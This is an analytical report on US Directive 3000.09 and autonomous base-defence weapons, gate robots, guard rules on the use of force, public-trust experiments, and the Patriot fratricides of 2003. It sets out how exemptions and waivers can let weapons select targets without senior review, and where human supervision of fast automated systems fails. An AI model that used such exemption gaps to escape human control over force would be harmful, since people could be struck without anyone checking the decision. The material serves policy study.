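Every weapon under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, has to pass realistic trials. The Department of Defense must have "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get more input from the operator. For a gun beside a runway, the limits might include a fixed arc of fire and a maximum range.

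The 2012 wording required tests to "ensure" these results. The newer wording is more realistic about what testing can prove, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

The directive's definition of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and faulty software. Developers must reduce the chance and the consequences of failures, but they don't have to reach the lowest possible level of risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore accepts some risk that a weapon will hit something its operator did not intend, and how much it accepts depends on the mission.

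The controls must make clear which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator. If developers follow this rule, a gun's crew should know whether an "automated" gun only aims or also fires, even where the Air Force's public descriptions don't make this clear.

Developers must also test any changes they make after a weapon's first operational trials, to confirm that its safety features still work. This could be demanding for counter-drone software, which needs frequent updates as new drones appear. The directive also requires tests to confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly with new data, so the ability to update quickly is itself part of safety.

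There is some evidence that the Pentagon struggles to meet its own standards for AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to conform to the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 29 of the strategy's 64 actions were unfinished in April 2026, according to UA.News' *GAO*. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey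 doesn't establish that any base weapon broke the directive. But the office that teaches these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, which probably made it harder for developers to get advice.

### Approval from the top

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

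At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and limits the damage from failures. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have test results and a full legal review, and must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

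An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings take it outside what officials approved. An existing gun that engineers convert to choose its own targets also needs a new review, unless its new use is exempt.

A small company could probably build an early prototype for the Air Force before the first approval is due, because for most projects formal development starts only after a preliminary design review. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, even if the Air Force still calls it a prototype. A trial gun that guards a working base therefore counts as fielded, but one that fires only in an exercise does not.

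### The exception for bases under attack

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, and one of the exemptions describes the defence of an air base. The Department of Defense wrote that exemption into the 2012 text and reworded it in 2023.

| Condition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
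| Purpose | Local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same |
| Place | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel" |
| Location of the weapon | Not specified | May be networked and "not co-located with the installation" |

Neither version forbids autonomous weapons that select people as targets. Such weapons fall outside the exemption, so senior officials must review them and may approve them.

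The 2012 and 2023 wordings may be close in practice, although the 2023 reference to materiel looks stricter. Trucks and crewed aircraft are materiel, even with people inside. On a plain reading, both versions exempt a supervised gun that fires at a truck ramming the gate, since the gun selects the truck and not its driver. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply, but the Mitchell Institute's proposal to label aircraft as crewed or uncrewed would give pilots a protection that the exemption doesn't clearly provide.

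The directive's glossary defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". Ninety Shaheds first seen at 5 miles would surely qualify as a saturation attack if the base had one operator approving shots. A quadcopter that hovers over a hangar for ten minutes would probably not be time-critical. A single fast drone is harder to classify. If the base detects it at 2 kilometres, it may arrive in 43 seconds, which is arguably time-critical, but detection at 20 kilometres leaves about seven minutes. A base with worse sensors can therefore more easily justify letting its weapons select targets without an operator.

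Whether a weapon is exempt depends on its intended use, not on the circumstances of each shot. Regional commanders must still make sure nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exemption's terms. A base that left a gun in automatic mode all year, firing at any lone drone that strayed over the fence, would arguably break that rule, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out.

The wording on networked defence, added in 2023, suits modern bases. A gun can qualify even if it is some miles from the runway and its radar and supervisor are elsewhere. The defence has to be "local", but the directive sets no distance. The farther the gun is from its supervisor, the more the defence depends on the link between them. A remote gun that keeps choosing targets after losing contact seems not to qualify, because its supervisor can no longer stop it.

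The 2023 text also exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. This exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. If drones parked at a forward airfield count as "operationally deployed", which is uncertain, a weapon guarding them would face looser conditions than one guarding the airfield's people.

Another change affects armed robots and interceptor drones. The 2012 text prohibited designing semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to choose new targets after losing contact, a rule Endsley quoted in 2015. The 2023 text does not include this rule. A weapon designed to choose new targets in that situation now has an autonomous mode, so its developer must get approval unless an exemption applies.

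Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the normal approvals for buying equipment. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require a written record of the reason for each exemption before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure whether a weapon is exempt can consult a department-wide working group, but the directive doesn't require it to.

### Waivers and secrecy

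The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive specified that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits that limit, but the waiver still applies only to the senior reviews and their conditions. The directive separately requires the services to test every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify and to review its legality. Those requirements still apply after a waiver, as does the human judgment standard.

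Congress also requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary of the law. The Pentagon must also report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

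These notices go to Congress, so the public may never learn of a waiver. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Without a public list, nobody outside the government can tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

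### Four machines at one base

The table applies the 2023 rules to four machines that a base might use. The classification depends on who selects the target, so most of the machines appear more than once.

| Machine | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol robot | Outside it | Not needed |
| Jammer, operator picks each drone | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Jammer that picks drones itself | Autonomous | Exempt, even without a supervisor |
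| Gun, operator picks each drone | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Gun that picks drones itself in a raid, with a supervisor | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
| The same gun without a supervisor | Autonomous | Needed |
| Swarm, operator picks each intruder | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Swarm that picks people itself | Autonomous | Needed, even with a supervisor |

The directive applies if the base gives the patrol robot a stun device, even if a guard triggers every shock. It is less clear whether the directive covers an unarmed robot whose software marks targets for a gun elsewhere. The robot and the gun look like parts of one weapon system, and exempting the robot would exempt the part that selects the target.

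The rules restrict jammers the least. The directive exempts any autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and the 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. This exemption requires neither a supervisor nor an attack in progress. High-power microwaves probably qualify too. A laser that burns a drone until it falls is less clearly non-lethal, but it would qualify for the base-defence exemption if it had a supervisor and was used during a raid.

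This leniency is reasonable if the worst result is a lost drone, but jamming can also affect radios and satellite navigation that other aircraft use. The exemption depends only on what the operator intends to attack, regardless of who else relies on the same signals, so testers and frequency managers have to catch that problem.

A gun can qualify as operator-supervised because a person watching the screen can stop it between bursts. The fire-and-forget interceptor that the Air Force wants may not qualify, because no operator could end the engagement if the interceptor selected its own target and could not be called back. It would then need senior review, even for use against a raid. If an operator picks the target before launch, the same interceptor is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. A manufacturer could also avoid the review by adding a reliable abort command.

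The swarm that engages intruders would need senior approval if the intruders were people, because people are not materiel. The exemption for non-lethal force covers only equipment, so a drone that chose a person by itself and shone a dazzling light at them would need the same approvals as one that fired a bullet. A supervised swarm could be exempt if the intruders were other drones. In its September request for a swarm to "defend" a perimeter, the Air Force did not specify whether the targets would be people or drones, which is the most important question under the directive. Even with senior approval, whether force against a particular person at the gate was lawful would depend on other rules.

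### The overdue update

President Trump's June 5 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. In August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text. No revised version appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, though the law requires it to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days.

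The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a yearly review of the directive and calls for AI that respects the chain of command. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A gun supervised by an operator could meet that definition. The memorandum neither tells the Pentagon to drop the human judgment standard nor requires a person to approve each shot.

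Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month with concerns about a hasty rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment over force. His worry has some basis, because the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

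Outside analysts are more concerned with the definitions. Tan would update them rather than replace them, and Bondar and Mande of CSIS want them to cover targeting software. That change might not send many more base-defence systems to senior review, since software that directs supervised guns against a drone raid could use the same exemption. It would mainly affect testing, because an update to the command software at hundreds of bases would clearly count as a change to a weapon.

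### Shooting at drones over the United States

Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon builds, approves and uses weapons. It does not authorize a base to attack a drone over American soil. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, and destroying or jamming one can be a crime. The main exception for the military is section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress first passed in 2016. If a drone threatens a covered facility, section 130i allows the military to track it, warn its operator, jam it, seize it or use reasonable force to destroy it.

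What a base can do depends as much on whether this section covers it as on which weapons it owns. Congress at first covered only sites connected with nuclear deterrence, missile defence and military space operations, and added other missions in 2017. A base that isn't covered could own a working jammer and have no power under this section to use it.

Section 130i gives its powers to the secretary of defense, who may authorise service members and civilian employees with security duties to use them. It was written for decisions made by people and does not address weapons that choose drones by themselves. Presumably the person who switches on such a weapon is using the authority, just as a commander who does so exercises judgment under the directive. But that person acts before knowing which drone will come, and the law depends on whether the drone poses a threat. This is a strong reason to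 involve a person in each decision to act against a drone over an American town, where most stray drones belong to hobbyists and businesses, regardless of what Directive 3000.09 allows.

The Pentagon must also coordinate with the Transportation Department and the Federal Aviation Administration when its use of section 130i might affect air safety. In November 2026 federal agencies reached a new agreement on countering unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

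### Task Force 401

Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon launched in 2025, coordinates counter-drone policy and purchases across the armed forces and with other agencies and allies. It chose Lattice and runs the trial of lasers and microwaves. Since a Hegseth memo of September 28, 2026, it also collects officials' refusals of requests to use counter-drone equipment.

A base may wait months for permission to use a new system, and the memo is meant to shorten that wait. Officials must treat delay as a risk, and anyone who denies a request must send the task force a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If officials don't respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information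 they need. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues.

None of this speeds up the decision to fire. The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo doesn't change the rules for operational use, including those under section 130i. So a base may get a jammer sooner but still need the same authority to switch it on.

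*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task force spokesperson as saying the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth reissued the memo on November 5. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate legal support and fielding reviews, and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. The task force, which is responsible for getting weapons to bases quickly, now has a larger part in handling the legal paperwork, although the reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel.

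The process mostly pushes officials to approve requests. An official who refuses one must justify it in writing to a body whose job is to stop drones, and the published accounts mention no similar report for an approval that goes wrong. That may be a fair correction if officials were blocking safe equipment out of habit. Under the memo, a delivery also counts as a success only once trained people can use the system lawfully and safely.

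Reusing earlier approvals may be the riskiest shortcut. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and it must use clearances that other services and agencies have already given. This saves time when two bases are alike. But a gun that passed its review in the Arizona desert could endanger houses beside a base near a city, so the quicker process is safe only if officials treat the move as a material change.

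## May a robot use force on a person at the gate, and would people accept it?

US rules do not forbid a robot to use force on a person at an air base gate, but a robot that chose its own target would need senior approval, even if it only shone a dazzling light. Whether or not a guard chose the target, the robot would be doing a job that already has rules on force, which the Pentagon and the Air Force wrote for human guards. In experiments, volunteers have been fairly willing to accept an armed robot at a military checkpoint, but their opinions are poor evidence of whether it would treat visitors correctly.

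### Who comes to a gate

A person walking towards a gate is almost certainly not part of an attack, unlike a missile flying towards a runway, which almost certainly is. Most people who arrive work on the base, live there or are delivering something. Many of those the guards stop have probably brought the wrong card, taken a wrong turn or misunderstood an instruction. But a few do mean harm, and intruders have got into bases before, including Joint Base Andrews, so the guards can't let everyone in unchecked.

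Because attackers are rare, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 5,000 people a day come to a base's gates and that one in 100,000 is an attacker, though the real share is probably far lower. If a robot's software flags 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, in 20 days it would flag about 1,000 harmless people and one attacker. If engineers cut the false alarms to one in 10,000, it would still flag ten harmless people for each attacker. That error rate is tolerable if a guard comes over to talk to each person flagged, but not if the robot uses a weapon on them.

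Guards also usually have more time to decide at a gate than during an air attack. A person walking at 5 km/h needs about 14 seconds to cover the last 20 metres. In that time, a guard at the gate, or one in the control room speaking through the robot, can call out or ask a question, although the remote guard may get used to approving whatever the software recommends. There is less time with vehicles, since a car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in about 7 seconds. The argument that people decide too slowly, which is persuasive for missiles, therefore applies at a gate mainly to cars and trucks.

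### Rules written for guards

Guards at a gate have to judge what a person is doing before they use force, while troops in battle follow rules of engagement and may attack enemy fighters simply because they are enemy fighters. The guards follow the standing rules for the use of force, a 2005 text that the Department of Defense (2023) released in part after a freedom of information request. These rules cover security duties at every US military installation, at home and abroad, unless the secretary of defense orders otherwise. The Air Force still relied on them when it rewrote its own instruction in 2025.

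Under the rules of engagement, commanders may generally use any lawful weapon that nobody above them has restricted, but guards need the secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic that the standing rules don't already approve. The standing rules approve non-lethal weapons, including pepper spray, if the service has approved them and issued them to the unit. However, the drafters presumably assumed that a guard would operate the spray. If software triggers it instead, a lawyer could reasonably call that a new tactic and send the question to the secretary.

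The Department of Defense's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), a directive the Department of War still listed in August 2026, requires guards to use a reasonable amount of force. The Department of the Air Force's *Arming and Use of Force* (2025) takes its test of reasonableness from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case about the police. The test is how a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen the situation, without hindsight.

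Force is normally a last resort. When there is time, guards should warn a threatening person and give them a chance to stop or withdraw, although the guards may sometimes have a duty to arrest the person instead. Guards may briefly detain someone who enters a secured area without permission or refuses to leave it.

Guards may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably work, and generally only against someone who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. There are exceptions for protecting a few kinds of property, such as nuclear weapons and explosives, and for some arrests and escapes. Guards must give a spoken warning first if they can do so without adding to the danger. At an air base in the United States, they may not fire warning shots.

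The Air Force also describes how force should change with a person's behaviour. Guards use requests and commands with a cooperative person. They may lift, carry or hold someone who ignores commands but doesn't otherwise resist, and use stronger techniques on someone who pushes or moves away. Firearms are for use against a person who has the intent, opportunity and ability to kill or gravely injure someone.

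A wheeled robot with a loudspeaker and a dazzling light has no options in the middle of this range. It can't take a confused visitor by the elbow and turn them around, so when talking fails, its next step is a weapon. A guard standing beside it could turn the visitor around, but then the base would save little on guards.

The Air Force instruction is ambiguous about how much force guards may use. One paragraph requires "the minimum necessary" force, while another says guards need not use the minimum in every case, as long as the force is reasonable. Guards can settle this with common sense, but a programmer would have to pick one version. That choice might determine whether a robot dazzles someone or waits two minutes for a patrol.

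### What a machine would have to judge

The Air Force advises guards to consider three things before they use or increase force: whether the person is able to carry out a threat, whether they are in a position to do so, and what they seem to intend. The table lists these judgments and some others, with examples of what sensors might contribute.

| Judgment | What sensors could supply | What someone or something must still work out |
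|---|---|---|
| Is the person authorised? | A badge scan or face match | Whether a rejected badge is stolen, expired or just dirty |
| Ability | The shape of an object, the size of a vehicle | Whether the object is a rifle or a tripod |
| Opportunity | Distance, speed, barriers in the way | Whether the person could act before a patrol arrives |
| Intent | Movement, words, tone of voice | Whether someone who keeps walking is hostile, deaf, drunk or lost |
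| Warning | A record that the loudspeaker played it | Whether the person heard and understood it |
| Amount of force | Rough age and build | Whether the person has a condition that makes the weapon dangerous |
| Bystanders | Their number and position | Who might step into the way |

A robot can probably judge distance and speed better than a person, and it doesn't get bored on a night shift. Intent is much harder to judge. People misjudge it too, sometimes because they are frightened, but a guard can ask an unplanned question, and the answer often makes the person's intent clear. The Air Force also lists a person's mental health, apparent intoxication and history of violence among the factors that courts consider, and a camera would reveal little about most of these.

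Under the Air Force instruction, reasonableness and a person's actions "cannot be defined mechanically". The phrase echoes a court's comment on a legal test, so it does not ban machines. However, a rule to dazzle anyone who takes three more steps after the final warning would be a mechanical definition. Software that learns from examples could avoid such fixed rules, but its developers might struggle to explain a particular decision, and anyone who uses deadly force must be able to explain why it was reasonable.

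A robot could respond to an attack with less force than a human guard. A guard attacked with an iron bar may have to shoot to survive. If the target is a robot, the Air Force risks losing only property, and guards may not use deadly force to protect most property. The Air Force could therefore program the robot to take the blow. Giving the robot a gun would undo some of this advantage, because the Department of Defense's standing rules list arms and ammunition as examples of "inherently dangerous property", and guards may use deadly force to prevent its theft.

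The rules also depend on the threat of punishment. A guard who disobeys the instruction's main paragraphs on force commits an offence under military law. The boards that review incidents include a psychologist and a first-line security forces supervisor who doesn't know the people involved. A robot's recordings might be more useful to the board than a shaken guard's memory. But the board can't discipline a robot, so it would have to ask what the commander who switched it on or the engineers who built it should have known.

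### Weapons that are not meant to kill

A gate robot would most plausibly carry a non-lethal weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), the effects of such weapons are supposed to be reversible, but some risk of death remains. The Pentagon's directive for guards uses the term "less than deadly force" for that reason.

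Guards who use such force must arrange prompt medical help if the person needs it, for example after an asthmatic reaction to pepper spray. A lone robot could call an ambulance, but until the ambulance came it could do little for someone struggling to breathe.

The Air Force applies the same test of reasonableness to less-lethal force as to deadly force, so a decision to dazzle someone also needs a good reason. Having non-lethal weapons does not oblige anyone to use them first. Buying a robot that can dazzle people therefore does not commit a base to shooting fewer of them, although avoiding lethal force is one benefit the Department of Defense hopes for.

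Developers must study a non-lethal weapon's effects on people, and the service must have its lawyers review the purchase. For a robot, those studies ought to cover the situations in which its software would fire, because dazzling someone may cause a pedestrian to stumble into a traffic lane or a driver to hit the guard's booth. Guards need practical, scenario-based training every 12 months to use these weapons. The nearest equivalent for a robot would be testing each new version of its software in the same scenarios.

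Some machines that use force at a gate don't look like robots, such as an active vehicle barrier, which can rise to block a road. If the barrier is already up and visible, the Air Force generally treats it as physical security, like a fence. If guards raise it to stop a vehicle that seems threatening, it generally counts as a non-lethal weapon, even though a driver who hits it could die. A barrier that rose by itself when a car approached too fast would therefore arguably be an autonomous weapon. Because guards have only seconds to act, the barrier is probably also the best candidate for automation at a gate, but a false alarm could kill someone whose brakes had failed.

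The rules for weapons and the rules for guards also differ on vehicles, so a gun that needs no senior review could still be unlawful to use on a particular truck. Under Directive 3000.09, a supervised gun that fires at a truck ramming the gate may be exempt from senior review. Guards, however, may not fire just to disable a moving vehicle that poses no threat. They may fire at the driver or a passenger only if they have reason to believe that this person poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Department of Defense adds that they must weigh the risk to the public from a crash or a ricochet.

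### Two hundred people watch a robot dazzle a visitor

The most direct evidence on whether people would accept such a robot comes from experiments involving the Air Force Research Laboratory. For *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 volunteers a two-minute video of a robot guarding a secure area. The volunteers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their average age was 37, and 63 percent were men.

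In the video, the robot, which has arms and a male voice, checks the badges of three men. It lets two through but refuses the third and tells him to go to the main security facility. He looks confused and comes closer, and the robot gives a final warning. When he approaches again to rescan his badge, the robot signals that it may use force and flashes a high-intensity strobe light at him. He covers his eyes and moves away. The researchers deliberately left it uncertain whether the man or the robot was at fault.

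The robot follows the rules for guards in some respects, because it warns the man and gives him a chance to leave. But nothing in the published description suggests that he is armed or means harm, and a guard could have told him what was wrong with his badge.

The volunteers then rated how much they wanted to use such a robot in eleven settings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Setting | Mean rating |
|---|---|
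| Military installation | 3.46 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 |
| Government building | 3.06 |
| Police station | 2.89 |
| Crowd control at a public military event | 2.75 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 |
| College campus | 2.57 |
| Hospital | 2.40 |
| Crowd control at a public social event | 2.36 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Home | 2.00 |

A rating of 3 is neutral. The margin of error on the top four ratings is about 0.18 either way, so only the first two settings, both military, score clearly above neutral. Even there, support was lukewarm. The ratings for a military installation had a standard deviation of 1.26, so the volunteers disagreed a good deal, and a sizeable minority probably opposed the idea.

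Trust averaged 3.39 among men and 3.89 among women. The paper doesn't give the scale for these scores, but its ratings of the robot's trustworthiness ran from 1 to 7. If the trust scores did too, both averages fall below the midpoint of 4. The difference between men and women was statistically significant but small. The published test statistic implies that a woman picked at random would trust the robot more than a man picked at random about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if sex made no difference.

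The volunteers seem to have thought the robot could do its job but did not care whom it hurt. Men rated its ability at 4.30 but its benevolence, or concern for other people's welfare, at only 2.62. Women rated them at 4.73 and 3.11.

The result for women may depend on all three visitors being men. Gallimore and colleagues point out that women might have trusted the robot less after seeing it dazzle a woman. They also did not measure whether the volunteers believed the robot could really hurt anyone.

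### What changes people's trust

Personality explains some of the disagreement. Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, showed 316 Mechanical Turk volunteers a two-minute video of the same kind. Trust was related to agreeableness and to two beliefs about automation: that it works almost perfectly, and that a single error makes it worthless. Agreeableness, intellect and high expectations of automation were also related to how much people wanted such robots in public and military settings. A base can't choose its visitors by personality, so some would trust the robot too readily and others wouldn't trust it at all.

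*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) looked at the robot instead of the viewer, in an experiment with 320 people that varied how reliable the robot was and what it stated about its social intent. Two levels of reliability and four kinds of statement made eight groups, of about 40 people each if the groups were equal. Reliability and stated intent both affected how trustworthy people thought the robot was, and reliability also affected their trust in it.

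The paper suggests that information about a robot's programmed intent, and about whether its decision was reliable, may increase public acceptance, though this information would be useful to the public only if it were true. The effect of reliability is reassuring, because people ought to trust a robot less if it makes mistakes. The effect of stated intent is less reassuring, because a statement of good intentions is easy to add and doesn't help the software tell a confused visitor from an attacker.

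*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) describes a similar experiment with 340 Mechanical Turk volunteers. The researchers varied how much authority the robot had to decide and whether its stated intent was benevolent or self-protective. People trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent, and intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to act. The rules on force already give a gate robot little justification for defending itself, and this finding is another reason to program it not to.

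The experiments of 2019, 2021 and 2022 all found more support for military use than for public use. Their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, but the volunteers may have favoured military gates partly because they never expected to stand at one. The people who would face the robot are airmen, their families, contractors and delivery drivers. To learn whether they would accept it, researchers would have to ask them, preferably after the robot had turned some of them away.

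*Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the problem of reading intent. Its 118 participants worked with a simulated robot that checked a motorcade's route through a city. In each of 24 scenes, the robot reported whether it had found a threat. The researchers told half the participants that the robot relied on physical evidence, such as weapons detected by its sensors, and the other half that it read psychological cues, such as facial expressions. Some scenes contained more visible signs of danger, such as broken windows.

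Participants trusted the robot more when its verdict matched those signs. Lin and colleagues see this as a sensible use of prior odds, because an alarm is more likely to be right in a dangerous street. By the same logic, a guard at a quiet gate should doubt most alarms. But people may also trust a robot most when it confirms their first impression, and a guard's first impression of a visitor may rest on clothes or an accent.

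Several measures of participants' attitudes and personality predicted their trust in the robot better when it made psychological judgments. At a gate, a sensor that finds a gun provides evidence that a visitor could do harm, but assessing the visitor's intent requires a psychological judgment. If the same pattern holds there, two guards who receive the same warning about a visitor's intent may react quite differently because of their own attitudes and personalities.

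### Would visitors do as the robot told them?

In the video, the robot used force because the man did not follow its instructions. How often a robot would use force therefore depends partly on how readily people obey it. In the SKEMA business school interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, the marketing researcher says that people are less likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a human. Pitardi attributes this to people feeling that the robot is treating them less fairly.

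If that holds at a gate, the same harmless visitors would disobey a robot more often than a guard. Suppose a gate turns away 50 people a day, and one would ignore a guard but five would ignore a robot. If the robot's software treats disobedience as a sign of hostility, there would be five decisions a day about using force instead of one. The four extra decisions would arise because the robot lacks a guard's authority, even though the visitors are no more dangerous.

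Making the robot more menacing may not make people more likely to obey it. *Robot authority and human obedience* describes an experiment in which a robot acted as a security guard in a publicly accessible building and gave instructions to particular people. The robot's perceived aggressiveness had no significant effect on whether people obeyed. That doesn't prove that aggression makes no difference, but the experiment has an advantage over the videos because people met an actual robot and had to decide what to do.

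Research on fairness in security robots is still young. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) examines interactional fairness, which is roughly whether the robot treats a person with respect and explains itself, and distributive fairness, which is whether the outcomes are fair. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) looks at whether people accept a security robot more readily if it can offer rewards. Rewards might suit a shopping centre better than a military checkpoint, where an explanation would be more useful. If the third man in the video had an expired badge, telling him so and where to renew it might have ended the encounter without force.

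Public opposition can also end a project. New York's police cancelled a contract with the robot maker Boston Dynamics after a backlash against their robot dog, according to *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* by Marcu, Lin and colleagues. The paper adds that it is unclear how much the communities affected by security robots have helped to design them. An air base might see less open protest than a city, but airmen can't easily refuse to use the gate, so their silence would be weak evidence of consent.

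Public acceptance of a robot doesn't show that its decisions are right. Volunteers can approve of a robot that dazzles the wrong person, and some critics object to any machine deciding to use force on a person, even one that never makes a mistake. To find out how often a robot would be wrong, the Air Force could run its software alongside human guards, with no weapon attached, and have reviewers examine each case in which the software would have used force.

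At 5,000 arrivals a day, such a trial would cover 30,000 people in six days. If the software wrongly called for force on none of them, the Air Force could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in 10,000. At that rate, the software could still wrongly dazzle up to one person every two days. Hardly any real attackers would arrive during the trial, so the Air Force would need people to play them to test how the software handles an attack.

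## How well do people supervise weapons that act in seconds?

The Pentagon does not require senior review of a gun that selects drones by itself during a raid on a base, as long as an operator supervises it. That rule relies on the operator to notice a mistake and stop it in time. The record of air defence weapons gives only weak evidence that operators can do this. Some crews have fired at friendly aircraft that their software had mislabelled as missiles, and others have misread or ignored correct sensor data.

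A supervisor with a stop button has to notice that the weapon has chosen a target, realise that the choice is wrong, decide to overrule the software and press the button before the weapon hits. If the supervisor fails at any step, the result is the same as if nobody had been watching.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in a more crowded sky where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the Army never fully understood the difference.

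Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them.

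Several other safeguards failed too. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information about what else was in the air.

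The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. A minute is four times the 15 seconds assumed earlier for a careful approval, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the mistake. The crew also had almost nothing to check the software against. Requiring a person to approve a shot adds little protection if their only evidence is the software's label.

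US Central Command put more weight on the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with the crew's training to react quickly and trust the system. The British account is more useful to base defence planners because some transponders will always fail.

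After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

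An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence that looked clear to the board afterwards had not been clear at the time. He believes the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule was sensible, but it protected aircraft only if everyone in the chain remembered what "ready" would do.

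The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system worked in a "largely automatic" way and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The panel thought this would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for that war. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

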